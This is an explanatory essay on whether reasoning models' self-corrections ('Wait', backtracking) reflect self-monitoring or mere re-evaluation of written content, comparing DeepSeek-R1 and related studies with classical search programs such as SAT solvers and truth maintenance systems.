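# Error detection and backtracking in reasoning models: self-monitoring or re-evaluation of content?

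## What reasoning models do when they correct themselves

A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, to write a long chain of thought before it answers. The chain of thought for one problem is called a trace. Traces contain many revisions, points where the model withdraws, rechecks or replaces an earlier step, often after a word like "Wait" or "Alternatively". A revision that drops a whole line of reasoning and returns to an earlier point is called backtracking.

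When people correct their own reasoning, most observers would credit them with some awareness of their own thinking. Whether a reasoning model has such awareness is an open question. Its revisions might draw on information about its own processing, or the model might only be evaluating the problem and the steps already written, just as it would evaluate someone else's work. Much of the difficulty in answering comes from how these models produce text.

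### How a trace comes about

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes generation as a loop. At each step, the model takes the question and everything it has written so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampler draws one token, and the program appends it to the text. The loop runs until the model produces an end-of-text token or reaches its token limit. The loop never deletes text, so when a model "corrects" a step, it writes more text after the mistake, and the mistake remains part of the input to every later token.

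Chain of thought began in 2022 as a prompting technique, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* Researchers gave models examples of written-out reasoning, or just told them to think step by step, and the models did better on simple logic and maths problems. These chains mostly ran in one direction. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) compares two responses to the same problem. In one, the ordinary model GPT-4o follows a single approach and never verifies the result. In the other, a reasoning model tries several approaches and keeps checking them. OpenAI's o1 (2024) was the first prominent reasoning model. OpenAI published neither its traces nor its training recipe, so outside researchers had little to study until the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model in January 2025.

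### The "aha moment"

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model that had learned only to continue text. A program scored accuracy by checking each final answer against the known one or by running the model's code on test cases. A format reward of equal weight went to responses that put their reasoning between the required tags. Neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning.

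The training algorithm has the model attempt each question 16 times and scores every attempt against the rest:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and the reward counts only correctness, each right attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training applies that same score to every token in the attempt. So when a successful attempt contained "Wait", training raised the probability of "Wait" in that context, along with every other word in the attempt, useful or not, with no separate reward for catching errors.

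R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over training, and its responses grew much longer. DeepSeek's researchers also counted ten "reflective" words in the responses and found a five- to sevenfold rise, though this is a loose measure because the list includes "but" and "however". "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. Partway through an equation with nested square roots, one intermediate version broke off its algebra with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and went back to the first line. The researchers presented this as a model learning to rethink, and others adopted the phrase "aha moment".

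The timing of the spike is weaker evidence than it looks. At step 8,200 the team doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and a model allowed to write longer responses may simply write more of everything. A bigger problem is that the behaviour was present before any reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3-Base on 500 maths problems and found "Aha", "wait" and "verify the problem" in its output. On a question about Pascal's triangle it wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again."

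Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, tracked the word "wait" through the training of open models. They examined 18 runs in which reinforcement learning started from a base model that did not use the word. Accuracy on a standard set of 500 maths problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, yet in 17 of the 18 runs "wait" stayed below 0.05 occurrences per thousand tokens. One of these models improved from 10.8% to 91.4% and used the word four times in 2.4 million tokens. In the OLMo-3 model family, by contrast, "wait" became common during mid-training, a stage after the bulk of pretraining whose data included written reasoning traces. Its rate rose from 0.04 to 4.03 per thousand tokens in that stage, and later reinforcement learning raised it to about 12.7. Kou and colleagues also fine-tuned a small model to use the word and then applied reinforcement learning.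 The word disappeared while accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%.

Their largest model has 32 billion parameters, far fewer than R1-Zero, and they measured only the use of a word, though a model can re-check a step without using it. Still, the result makes it hard to treat "Wait" as something a model discovered about its own thinking. In most cases the word comes from text the model learned from, and later training makes it more frequent, leaves it unchanged or removes it, depending on the training method.

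### Activations, and what the cache holds

To predict the next token, a model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vector through a stack of layers that each change it. The intermediate vectors are the model's activations. Layers also combine information from different positions in the text. In the standard design, described in *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026), each layer turns a token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The model compares the query with the keys of all the tokens so far to determine how much of each token's value goes into the new vector. The program stores the keys and values of past tokens in a cache so that it only has to compute them for the newest token.

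One property of this arrangement constrains any account of self-correction. The model computes each new token from the cached activations of the earlier tokens, together with the newest token itself, and in a standard transformer the token sequence alone fixes those activations. Magarshak (2026), in *Sequential KV Cache Compression via Probabilistic Language Tries*, states this as a lemma:

$$KV_i = F(t_1, \dots, t_i)$$

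The left side is the set of keys and values at position $i$, the $t$'s are the tokens up to that point, and $F$ is a deterministic function defined by the model's weights. Later tokens do not change earlier entries, a property that *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) calls "causal prefix invariance". The lemma assumes fixed weights and no randomness in the computation, which is how people normally run these models. Models that carry their reasoning forward in vectors instead of written words need separate treatment. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) tracked such a model's leading answer from step to step and found that in 32% of cases it settled on one option and then switched to another, a kind of revision that is not recorded in written tokens.

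An ordinary reasoning model's only record of having written a step is the step itself. If an experimenter types "398" into a trace where the model would have sampled "398", the cache is identical. This does not rule out self-monitoring. Magarshak's point that the cache adds no information beyond the tokens holds for someone who also has the weights, but the activations still depend on which model reads the text. They can carry, for instance, how strongly the model favoured one number over another at an equals sign, and this would differ for another model reading the same text.

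A probe is one of the two main tools researchers use to look for an error signal, an internal state that carries information about whether the current reasoning is wrong, whether or not the text mentions it. The probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property, such as "this trace is wrong", from activations. Researchers label activations from many traces, fit the classifier, and test whether it predicts the labels on new traces. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) analyzed activations in a small pretrained model and found that the model already distinguished reflective from non-reflective states, although it rarely wrote anything reflective. A successful probe establishes only that the information is present, and the model may never use it.

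Steering gives more direct evidence of causation. Researchers add a chosen vector to the model's activations as it runs and observe how its behaviour changes. If adding an "uncertainty" vector makes the model recheck its steps more often, the vector has some influence on revision, though it may also disturb other things. Both tools work best where the right answer at every step is known. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026), for example, uses small models trained from scratch on an arithmetic game in which each move either keeps the target reachable or makes it unreachable.

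### One short trace under two readings

Suppose a model has to multiply 17 by 24 and writes this:

> 17 × 24 = 398. Wait, 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68. 340 + 68 = 408.

The first answer is ten short, and the recomputation gets it right.

On the self-monitoring reading, a revision rests on information about the model's own cognitive states or processes, used as such. In this example, the model might have given 408 a probability of 0.5 and 398 a probability of 0.3 at the first equals sign, and the sampler drew 398. The activations after "398" would then encode that the model had been uncertain about the multiplication, and this information about its own computation would raise the probability of "Wait".

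On the content reading, a model that revises its work relies only on evaluating the problem and the written steps, as it would evaluate anyone's text. Once the model had written "398", its context contained a false equation. It could have detected the error by checking divisibility, for example, since 24 is a multiple of 4, so the product must be too, and 398 is not. Or its layers may have computed the product again. On this reading, "Wait" became likely because the equation was wrong, and it would have become just as likely if a pupil had written the equation.

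The wording is consistent with both self-monitoring and re-evaluation of content. Everything after "Wait" is about numbers, and "Wait" itself does not show what prompted it. More personal wording would not settle the question. Marjanović and colleagues print a trace in which R1, the successor to R1-Zero, writes "I'm not super confident with these kinds of problems" when asked to add two bolts of fibre to half as many. Adding 2 and 1 is unlikely to have made the model uncertain. The phrase more likely comes from the training data, since DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on thousands of examples written in a conversational, human-like style before its reinforcement learning. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the company reduced the anthropomorphic language in its own descriptions after peer reviewers commented.

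A lean towards 408 at the equals sign is information about both the product of 17 and 24 and what the model was computing. The self-monitoring reading requires the model to use it as information about its own computation, for example by treating its calculation as unreliable and redoing it by a slower method. This is why the definition includes the words "used as such". If the model merely compares "408" with the "398" on the page, the content reading is sufficient.

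The self-monitoring reading therefore requires an internal state that tracks how the model's processing went and influences its revisions, so that changing this state while leaving the text alone would change what the model revises. That state cannot be a private memory of having written "398", because the cache contains no such memory. The content reading implies that the model treats the same steps the same way whoever wrote them, and that any error signal is an assessment of the steps. Under the content reading, working out that 17 × 24 is 408 and replacing 398 is still real error correction.

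The term "metacognition" does not help much in deciding between self-monitoring and re-evaluation of content. In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) observe that researchers often apply the term to plain reflection and revision of outputs, which matches the psychological concept only loosely. Some researchers go further and assign the two levels psychologists distinguish to parts of the text. *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?* (2026) treats reasoning tokens as the object level, which does the task, and answer tokens as the meta-level, which monitors and controls the object level.

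The answer may also vary between types of backtracking and between models. Under the coding scheme in *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026), backtracking includes admitting an error, pausing to re-read the problem, changing strategy and realising that a detail is missing. Re-reading the problem looks like re-evaluation of content, while dropping a strategy because it is getting nowhere could draw on a record of progress. Some revisions may not be a response to anything. In the fibre problem, R1 confirms its answer of 3 and then questions the same phrase twice more. Marjanović and colleagues call this rumination and argue that such repeated re-examination "does not indicate faithful process monitoring". That is a fair argument against good monitoring in one model, but R1 could still be monitoring itself poorly. The same researchers found that Alibaba's Qwen3 reasons much like R1, while OpenAI's gpt-oss follows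 a very different pattern.

### Which models researchers can examine

Researchers need the raw trace to study revisions. To use probes or steering, they also need the activations, which in practice means having the weights. Most experiments therefore use open models such as R1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss. In spring 2025, Marjanović and colleagues could still list Google's Gemini 2.5 as a closed model with accessible reasoning chains. By July 2026, Quanta Magazine reported, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all had a policy of not publicly revealing raw chains of thought. When an OpenAI model solved a well-known open problem in geometry in May 2026, the company released a "rewritten summary" of its reasoning, which two human experts had produced with the help of another model. Researchers can't use such a summary to study where the model backtracked.

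These experiments rely on open models, and researchers on both sides of the dispute over AI reasoning told Quanta Magazine that negative findings, especially those from smaller open models, may not carry over to the newest commercial ones. Many experiments also use distilled models, which are smaller models trained on a larger one's output. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), for example, uses two distilled versions of R1, with 14 and 8 billion parameters. DeepSeek made its distilled models by fine-tuning existing ones on about 800,000 samples, and did not then train them with reinforcement learning. Kou and colleagues found that "wait" rose from under 0.01 to 3.25 per thousand tokens in the 32-billion-parameter version. A distilled model like this learned to write "Wait" by imitating another model's traces, including that model's reactions to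 mistakes.

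## Recovering from dead ends in classical search programs

Decades before language models existed, programmers wrote software that abandons a failed attempt and returns to an earlier point. Because people designed every step, we know what makes these programs back up, so they are a useful comparison for reasoning models.

### Choose, test, undo

The simplest method is chronological backtracking. The program builds a solution one choice at a time and checks whether each choice breaks a rule, given the choices already made. If it does, the program tries the next option. When it runs out of options, it undoes the previous choice and tries the next option there.

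Take the four-queens puzzle, which asks for four queens on a 4 × 4 board with no two sharing a row, column or diagonal. The program places one queen per row and tries the columns from left to right. The first queen goes in row 1, column 1. In row 2, column 1 is below the first queen and column 2 is diagonal to it, so the second queen goes in column 3:

```
Q . . .
. . Q .
. . . .
. . . .
```

In row 3, columns 1 and 3 already have queens, and columns 2 and 4 are both diagonal to the second queen. No option is left, so the program makes its first undo and moves the second queen to column 4. The search fails again further down, so the program moves the first queen to column 2 and then finds a solution with queens in columns 2, 4, 1 and 3.

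The program stores only the positions of the queens and the next column to try in each row, so it keeps no record of why row 3 failed. After the undo, the only trace of the second queen's placement in column 3 is that this column is ruled out for her. A reasoning model cannot clear its memory like this because its abandoned steps stay in the text.

### Learning from a conflict

Chronological backtracking can run into the same failure many times, because it undoes the most recent choices first and keeps no record of their effects. Modern SAT solvers avoid much of this repetition. A SAT solver tries to set variables to true or false so that a logical formula is true. The formula is a set of clauses, each a list of alternatives of which at least one must hold. *Conflict-Driven Clause Learning SAT Solvers* (Marques-Silva, Lynce and Malik, 2008) lists applications that include hardware and software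 verification, planning and bioinformatics.

Suppose a solver has to decide which of six software packages, A to F, to install, under four rules:

1. C needs D: $\lnot c \lor d$
2. A and D together need E: $\lnot a \lor \lnot d \lor e$
3. D and E cannot both be installed: $\lnot d \lor \lnot e$
4. B needs F: $\lnot b \lor f$

The solver first guesses that $a$ is true. It labels this guess decision level 1, and nothing follows from it yet. At level 2 it guesses that $b$ is true, and rule 4 forces $f$ to be true. At level 3 it guesses that $c$ is true. Rule 1 now forces $d$, and rule 2, with $a$ and $d$ both true, forces $e$. That breaks rule 3, so the solver has a conflict.

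As it goes, the solver builds an implication graph, a record of which values were guesses and which values forced which others. Here the graph has an arrow from $b$ to $f$, one from $c$ to $d$, and arrows from $a$ and $d$ to $e$. The solver works backwards from the conflict. Rule 3 failed because $d$ and $e$ were both true, and $e$ was true because $a$ and $d$ were. So $a$ and $d$ are enough to cause the failure, and the solver adds a new clause that forbids the pair:

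$$\lnot a \lor \lnot d$$

The solver then jumps back to level 1, the earliest level at which the new clause forces a value. It keeps $a$ and drops everything after it, including the guess about $b$, which played no part in the conflict. With $a$ true, the new clause forces $d$ to be false, and rule 1 then forces $c$ to be false. If the solver later tries leaving B out, it will not have to rediscover that A and C cannot be combined.

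This method, conflict-driven clause learning, dates from the 1990s. In *GRASP*, Marques-Silva and Sakallah describe an early solver of this kind as "premised on the inevitability of conflicts during the search". Such a program routinely uses failures as a source of information, and much of its speed comes from analysing them well.

### Programs that record their reasons

The same idea appeared about twenty years earlier in *Forward Reasoning and Dependency-Directed Backtracking in a System for Computer-Aided Circuit Analysis* (Stallman and Sussman, 1976), which describes a program for analysing electrical circuits. The program attached a justification to every fact it deduced, naming the rule and the earlier facts it had used. Users could read the justifications to see how the analysis worked. When an analysis failed, the program used them to cut down the search, a method Stallman and Sussman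 called dependency-directed backtracking.

Zabih, McAllester and Chapman (1987), in *Non-Deterministic Lisp with Dependency-Directed Backtracking*, explain the method with a problem like map colouring, in which neighbouring points need different colours. If no solution can have both point *p* and point *m* red, the program stores that pair of choices as a "nogood" and skips every branch that contains both. In their example tree, one nogood with two choices removes about a quarter of the search, and a nogood with a single choice would remove about half. But if the program overlooks a choice that contributed to a failure, the nogood becomes too broad, and in the same example it would rule out the only solution.

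Truth maintenance systems turned this record-keeping into a general component that other programs could use. *Truth Maintenance Systems For Problem Solving* (Doyle, 1977) describes a system that stores the reasons for a program's beliefs and works out which beliefs those reasons still support. A belief can depend on other beliefs, and the system represents an assumption as a belief that depends on the absence of another.

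Suppose a circuit program assumes that a switch is open unless it has reason to believe the switch is closed. From this assumption it deduces that no current flows through a resistor, and then deduces a voltage. A separate deduction that does not depend on the switch gives a different value for the same voltage. The program traces the contradiction back through the justifications to the assumption about the switch, and records a reason to believe that the switch is closed. The assumption then loses its support, as do the beliefs about the current and the first voltage, while beliefs with independent support remain. A program that backtracks chronologically would have undone its latest choice first, even if that choice was unrelated to the switch.

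### The argument from classical search

All of these programs detect failures and revise what they did, and the more advanced ones also learn to avoid the same failure. Yet few people would say that a SAT solver monitors its own mind. If it does not, error recovery alone cannot show self-monitoring. Reasoning models may still monitor themselves, but writing "Wait" and changing course is not enough to show that they do.

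Programmers wrote the solver's conflict test, while a reasoning model acquired its own through training, but a learned test can still examine only the problem. A chess program that learns to evaluate positions from millions of games is still evaluating the board. Training does make it harder for outsiders to know what the test uses. The queens program tests only the positions of queens because its programmer wrote it that way. Nobody specified what a language model's error detection depends on, so it could have come to use information about the model's own processing, and researchers have to find out by experiment whether it does.

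Another weakness of the comparison is that the queens program never misapplies a rule. Its second queen stood on a legal square that led to a dead end, whereas a model that writes "17 × 24 = 398" has made an error. A system that makes errors could benefit from information about how reliable its last computation was, which a SAT solver doesn't need. Classical search is therefore a better comparison for a model that drops an unpromising approach than for one that catches an error. Many simple mechanisms also catch errors, though. Error-correcting computer memory detects and repairs its own corrupted bits, and nobody takes this as a sign of a mind that monitors itself.

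The queens program represents almost only the problem, since its one record of its own activity is the list of columns it has tried. The clause-learning solver represents more of its own search. The clause $\lnot a \lor \lnot d$ is a fact about the packages and would hold however the search was done. But the solver also records that $a$ was a guess at level 1, which depends on its search and not on the formula alone, and this record affects what it undoes. If it had guessed $b$ first, then $a$, then $c$, all six variables would have had the same values when the conflict arose, and the solver would have learned the same clause. But $a$ would have belonged to level 2, so the solver would have returned there and kept its guess about $b$.

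A SAT solver has a state that tracks its own processing and affects what it revises, which is the kind of state the self-monitoring reading requires. If researchers found such a state in a language model, it would be evidence against the reading that the model only re-evaluates content, but it might be no more than the kind of bookkeeping a SAT solver does.

Truth maintenance systems make the problem harder, because they were built to represent their own commitments. Doyle introduced his system as progress in a computer's ability to "understand and reason about its own reasoning faculties". Such a system withdraws a belief because of how it arrived at that belief. Two programs with exactly the same beliefs, held for different reasons, could therefore withdraw different ones in response to the same new information. This is a good reason to describe truth maintenance as self-monitoring.

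There are two reasons to doubt that claim. First, the word "belief" may be too strong. In a later account of these systems, Doyle writes that they keep track of "what information has been computed from what", and that thinking of the items as beliefs is often convenient but the notion is much more general. A spreadsheet also tracks which cells depend on which and updates them when one changes, and hardly anyone would say it reflects on its reasoning. Second, the system has no independent access to the reasoning it records and relies on the problem-solving program to report it. Zabih and colleagues point out that this program can easily fail to report which choices led to a decision, and the truth maintenance system will then misidentify what caused a failure.

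Neither reason is decisive. People also give incomplete accounts of why they believe things, and a spreadsheet might be a very simple case of self-monitoring. So one could accept that all these programs have a thin kind of self-monitoring, with the queens program at the bottom, truth maintenance systems well above it, and metareasoning architectures, in which a separate component decides how the problem solver should spend its effort, higher still. This position is consistent, but it makes self-monitoring a much less interesting thing to find. If a reasoning model monitors itself only in the way a SAT solver does, that is no evidence that it is aware of its own thinking as a person is.

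Accepting the thin kind of self-monitoring also does not settle whether reasoning models have it. Programmers gave the SAT solver a record of its search and wrote the procedure that uses it. A language model has no such purpose-built record, and it might revise a step just by evaluating the step again. The queens program keeps almost no record of its reasoning and the truth maintenance system keeps a detailed one, yet both recover from dead ends. An observer who saw only that they recover could not tell which was which. So even under a generous definition of self-monitoring, whether a system monitors itself depends on what information it uses to recover.

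### Transformers trained on written search

In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) built a system halfway between classical programs and reasoning models. They had search programs write out their work as text, then trained a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, to predict that text. The task was Countdown, a game whose players combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 74, 24, 36 and 44 make 18, because 74 + 24 = 98, 36 + 44 = 80, and 98 − 80 = 18.

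One of the written searches for this problem starts with a bad step, 74 − 44 = 30. It tries some combinations of the remaining 24, 36 and 30, then writes "Moving to Node #0,4" and continues from a different branch. The researchers produced 500,000 such searches with 12 strategies, and only about 57% of them reached the target. They trained a model with 250 million parameters from scratch on these searches and another on correct solutions alone. On new problems, the model trained on searches solved 51.27% and the other solved 25.73%, even though the search model's training data contained far fewer correct solutions. The search model did slightly worse than the search programs on average. Unlike them, it had to do the arithmetic itself, and it made about two arithmetic errors per search.

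The text records each move to another branch but not the reason for choosing it. The original programs used simple scores. One was the distance between the target and the sum of the remaining numbers:

$$h = \left|T - \sum_i n_i\right|$$

With 24, 36 and 30 left and a target of 18, the score is |18 − (24 + 36 + 30)| = 72. Gandhi and colleagues left these scores out of the text, so the model had to evaluate states itself, in its activations. Answer reversals in latent reasoning models also happen in activations.

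At this stage of training, re-evaluation of content is enough to explain the backtracking. The model was learning to predict when another program would change branches, and that program's decisions depended on the numbers, the target and the search so far, not on the model's own uncertainty. The model would not have learned to catch mistakes from the training texts either, since the programs that generated them did arithmetic correctly.

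Once a model trains on its own searches, its errors affect the result, so information about its own reliability could become useful to it. Gandhi and colleagues trained models this way, both by repeatedly retraining them on their own successful searches and by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct and short ones. Accuracy rose by about five or six percentage points, and the models made fewer arithmetic errors. They also solved about 36% of a set of training problems that the search programs had failed on when producing the data, though another of the 12 strategies might have solved many of those. The models solved about 4% of the problems that none of the strategies could solve, so they went somewhat beyond what they had copied. The researchers did not test whether the models used any information about their own reliability, and left adding "reflection and self-evaluation" to future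 work.

Follow-up work makes it even harder to infer a model's internal process from its written search. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) inserts steps from a known optimal solution into a model's failed search. A program edits the search so that it reaches the next correct step, deletes what came after, and lets the model continue from there. The model is then fine-tuned on the result. The text looks like a search that went wrong and recovered, but the recovery came from a program that already had the answer.

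Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, tested whether it is worth training models to backtrack. They trained small models either on written searches or on correct solutions only. The models trained on solutions could make several independent attempts and succeeded if any was right. With equal computation, the models trained on searches did worse than these on Countdown but better on Sudoku. The quality of the training examples may partly explain the difference, since the program that generated the Sudoku searches solved 98% of its puzzles and the Countdown program only 57%.

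On Countdown, the backtracking model tended to make many mistakes on the same problems as the original program, while the model trained on solutions solved most problems in fewer than ten attempts. Qin and colleagues explain this by saying that people have a "meta-cognitive awareness that models lack": a child who learns to correct mistakes understands that the aim is the right answer, while a model copies the mistake along with the correction. Their experiment supports the claim that models copy mistakes, but it did not test for awareness. The models were also small, with 17 million parameters for Countdown and 38 million for Sudoku, and were trained only on games.

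Qin and colleagues also trained the models with reinforcement learning, using the same group-scoring method that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. The backtracking models improved at every level of computation and found search strategies that were not in their training data. The models trained on solutions became better at getting the answer in one attempt but gained less from making many attempts.

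## Whether visible revisions track actual errors

Reinforcement learning helped Qin and colleagues' backtracking models solve more puzzles, but this does not show that the models revise at the right moments. A model that revised at random could also benefit from the extra attempts. Before asking what information a revision is based on, we need to know whether revisions happen where the errors are.

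### Hits and false alarms

Psychologists describe a detector with two rates. For a reasoning model, the hit rate is the share of wrong steps that it revises, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right steps that it revises. Suppose a model writes 1,000 steps, of which 100 are wrong, and it revises 60 of the wrong steps and 90 of the right ones. Its hit rate $H$ is 60/100, or 0.6, and its false-alarm rate $F$ is 90/900, or 0.1. A standard measure of sensitivity combines the two:

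$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

The function $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. $z(0.6)$ is about 0.25 and $z(0.1)$ is about −1.28, so $d'$ is about 1.5. A model that revised right and wrong steps equally often would have a $d'$ of 0.

This model revises 60% of its wrong steps and 10% of its right ones, which is clearly better than chance. But right steps outnumber wrong ones nine to one, so only 60 of its 150 revisions (40%) address a real error. If only 20 of the 1,000 steps were wrong, the same rates would produce revisions of 12 wrong steps and 98 right ones, and 89% of the revisions would be needless. Many needless revisions in a trace are therefore weak evidence that a model can't detect its errors.

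The number of revisions alone is also weak evidence of how well a model detects its errors. A model with the same $d'$ that revises more readily might catch 84% of its wrong steps and recheck 30% of its right ones. So when "Wait" becomes more common during training, as it did in R1-Zero, the model may have started revising more readily without getting better at telling right steps from wrong ones.

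A model could achieve a high $d'$ either by redoing the arithmetic or by using information about its own reliability, so a high value would fit both readings of self-correction. If $d'$ were near zero, there would be very little self-correction for either reading to explain. Calculating $d'$ requires researchers to label every step in a trace as right or wrong, which is slow when traces are thousands of words long. Many studies instead measure whether traces with revisions end in the right answer more often, which is a poor substitute.

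### A million short traces

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, made this comparison on a very large scale. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-1.5B, using the group-scoring method behind R1-Zero. It learned one of three tasks in each run: maths problems, cryptic crossword clues, or Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles around a crowded grid to free one car. They tested 20 versions of the model from each run, saved at intervals during training. Each version attempted every test problem eight times at each of four temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly the sampler picks tokens. This produced 723,200 traces, and two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, added another 320,000 on maths.

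One study counted a "shift" only if the trace contained an explicit cue, such as "wait" or "that's wrong", and then a material change to the earlier reasoning. GPT-4o judged whether the reasoning had materially changed, and doubtful cases counted as no shift. Shifts appeared in 6.31% of all traces. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached the right answer in 2.57% of traces with a shift and 16.44% of traces without one. The study concluded that shifts are "symptoms of unstable inference behavior" and not a mechanism for self-correction.

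They also looked for cases closer to an "aha moment", in which earlier versions of the model had mostly failed a problem and shown few shifts, but traces with a shift now did better than average. On maths at the highest temperature, they found only 92 such cases among 16,000 combinations of problem and training stage, even with loose thresholds, and the average gain in those cases was indistinguishable from zero.

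The pooled accuracy figures look damning, but they mix three very different tasks:

| Task | Traces with a shift | Accuracy with a shift | Accuracy without a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswords | 1.2% | 20.1% | 9.6% |
| Maths | 2.6% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The model almost never solved a Rush Hour puzzle, with or without a shift. Shifts were also most common there, so Rush Hour supplied about 83% of the traces with a shift but only 41% of the others. Even if shifts had made no difference to accuracy within any of the three tasks, pooled accuracy would have been only about 5% for traces with a shift and 16% for the rest. Most of the pooled gap therefore comes from the mix of tasks. On crosswords, traces with a shift were more accurate than those without.

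The set-up also limits how well the results apply to the long traces of full-scale reasoning models. The maths prompt capped responses at 750 tokens, and GPT-4o received only the first 4,096 characters of the reasoning. The human annotators who checked GPT-4o's labels had instructions to exclude small arithmetic fixes, so they would not have counted a correction like 398 to 408. Some of the shifts were also not spontaneous, because the crossword prompt told the model to write "Wait, we need to reconsider" whenever a check failed.

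The researchers ran DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 maths problems, to see whether the pattern holds for stronger models, but their figures conflict. R1's shift rate is between 0.00% and 0.25% in the main text but about 5% in the tables. The tables also show R1 solving just over half of the problems and doing worse than GPT-4o. This is odd for a model trained to do mathematics, and the set-up may have cut its reasoning short.

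### Hard problems cause both errors and revisions

Mixing problems of different difficulty within one task creates the same confound as mixing tasks. On harder problems, a model makes more errors and more often hesitates, changes method or starts again. Traces with revisions therefore come disproportionately from hard problems, and would end in wrong answers more often even if revising had no effect on accuracy.

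To compare attempts at the same problem, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro used a regression that gives each problem its own baseline. This reduced the accuracy gap on maths from 18.4 percentage points to 8.3 for the smallest model, and from 37.9 to 8.3 for the 7-billion-parameter model. On crosswords, the advantage of traces with a shift fell from 10.5 points to 3.3, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. These adjusted figures average over all problems, including those the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails, where a revision can hardly affect the outcome. The gap may therefore be larger on problems of medium difficulty.

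The same method can test a simple version of the self-monitoring reading, in which a model revises when it is uncertain. The researchers measured uncertainty by entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens, and averaged it over each trace. When entropy was one standard deviation higher, the odds of a shift on the same problem roughly doubled on crosswords but fell by about 40% on maths. That counts against the idea that general uncertainty triggers revisions in maths, at least in a model this small. But an average over the whole trace can hide a single uncertain step, such as one where the model gives 398 and 408 similar probabilities after an equals sign.

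Another within-problem comparison found the opposite result on accuracy. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning ("thinking") models with "instruct" models, which developers train mainly to follow instructions. They tested 15 open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, some of which could also process images. Depending on the benchmark, self-correction appeared in about 21–55% of the thinking models' responses and 3–15% of the instruct models'. To control for difficulty, the researchers sampled eight traces on each of 250 maths problems from both versions of one model, Qwen3-4B. On the same problem, the thinking version's traces with self-correction were right 27 percentage points more often than those without it. For the instruct version, the difference was 8 points.

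Problem difficulty can distort the apparent link between expressed doubt and error. Across all the language-only models, responses that expressed uncertainty were correct about 14 points less often than those that didn't. But among responses to the same problem, the difference was under one point for the thinking version of Qwen3-4B. For this model, at least, expressed doubt was almost no help in identifying which attempts had gone wrong.

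A weakness of this study is that GPT-4o could see the correct answer when it labelled the traces, so it may have been more likely to label something a self-correction when the response ended correctly. This concern is serious because responses whose confidence GPT-4o judged to match the strength of their reasoning were right 99.6% of the time, which suggests that this other label may mostly restate the outcome. GPT-4o's labels agreed well with a manual check of 120 traces, but the manual check could share the same bias.

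### Noticing an error is different from repairing it

The positive and negative results could come from models that detect errors equally well. Suppose a model goes wrong in 50 of 100 attempts at a problem. It revises 30 of the wrong attempts and 5 of the right ones, which gives the same hit and false-alarm rates as before, and the 5 right attempts stay right after revision. Of the 65 attempts it doesn't revise, 45 are right, or 69%. If the model repairs 27 of the 30 wrong attempts it revises, 32 of its 35 revised attempts end up right, or 91%. If it repairs only 6, 11 of the 35 end up right, or 31%.

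Revision is thus associated with a 22-point gain in accuracy in one case and a 38-point loss in the other, although the model notices the same errors in both. In the extreme case, a model that noticed every error, never revised a correct attempt and repaired nothing would have 0% accuracy on the attempts it revised and 100% on the rest. Lower accuracy after a shift is therefore compatible with excellent error detection, so the data do not establish that shifts are mere instability.

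Nyandwi and colleagues come closer to measuring repair with what they call the recovery rate, the share of responses that reach the right answer among those with at least one detected failure:

| Benchmark | Thinking models | Instruct models |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (maths) | 40.8% | 17.8% |
| VisualPuzzles (visual reasoning) | 23.0% | 8.4% |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge in 14 fields) | 16.8% | 6.3% |
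| MathVista (maths with images) | 45.9% | 47.5% |
| MMMU (knowledge with images) | 32.9% | 33.8% |
| LogiQA2 (logical reasoning) | 11.1% | 24.5% |

Thinking models recover more than twice as often on three of the six benchmarks, about equally often on two, and less than half as often on LogiQA2. Among responses with a failure, those that contained self-correction were right 39 percentage points more often than those without it.

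However, a response can count as a "recovery" without correcting any error. The list of failures includes lucky guesses, meaning right answers reached by wrong reasoning, so every lucky guess counts as a recovery. It also includes skipping necessary steps, which can still lead to the right answer. Instruct models took more shortcuts on LogiQA2, in 34.2% of responses compared with 20.3%, which may be why they appear to recover better there. The maths result is more convincing because it agrees with the comparison on identical problems, although that comparison relied on the same judge.

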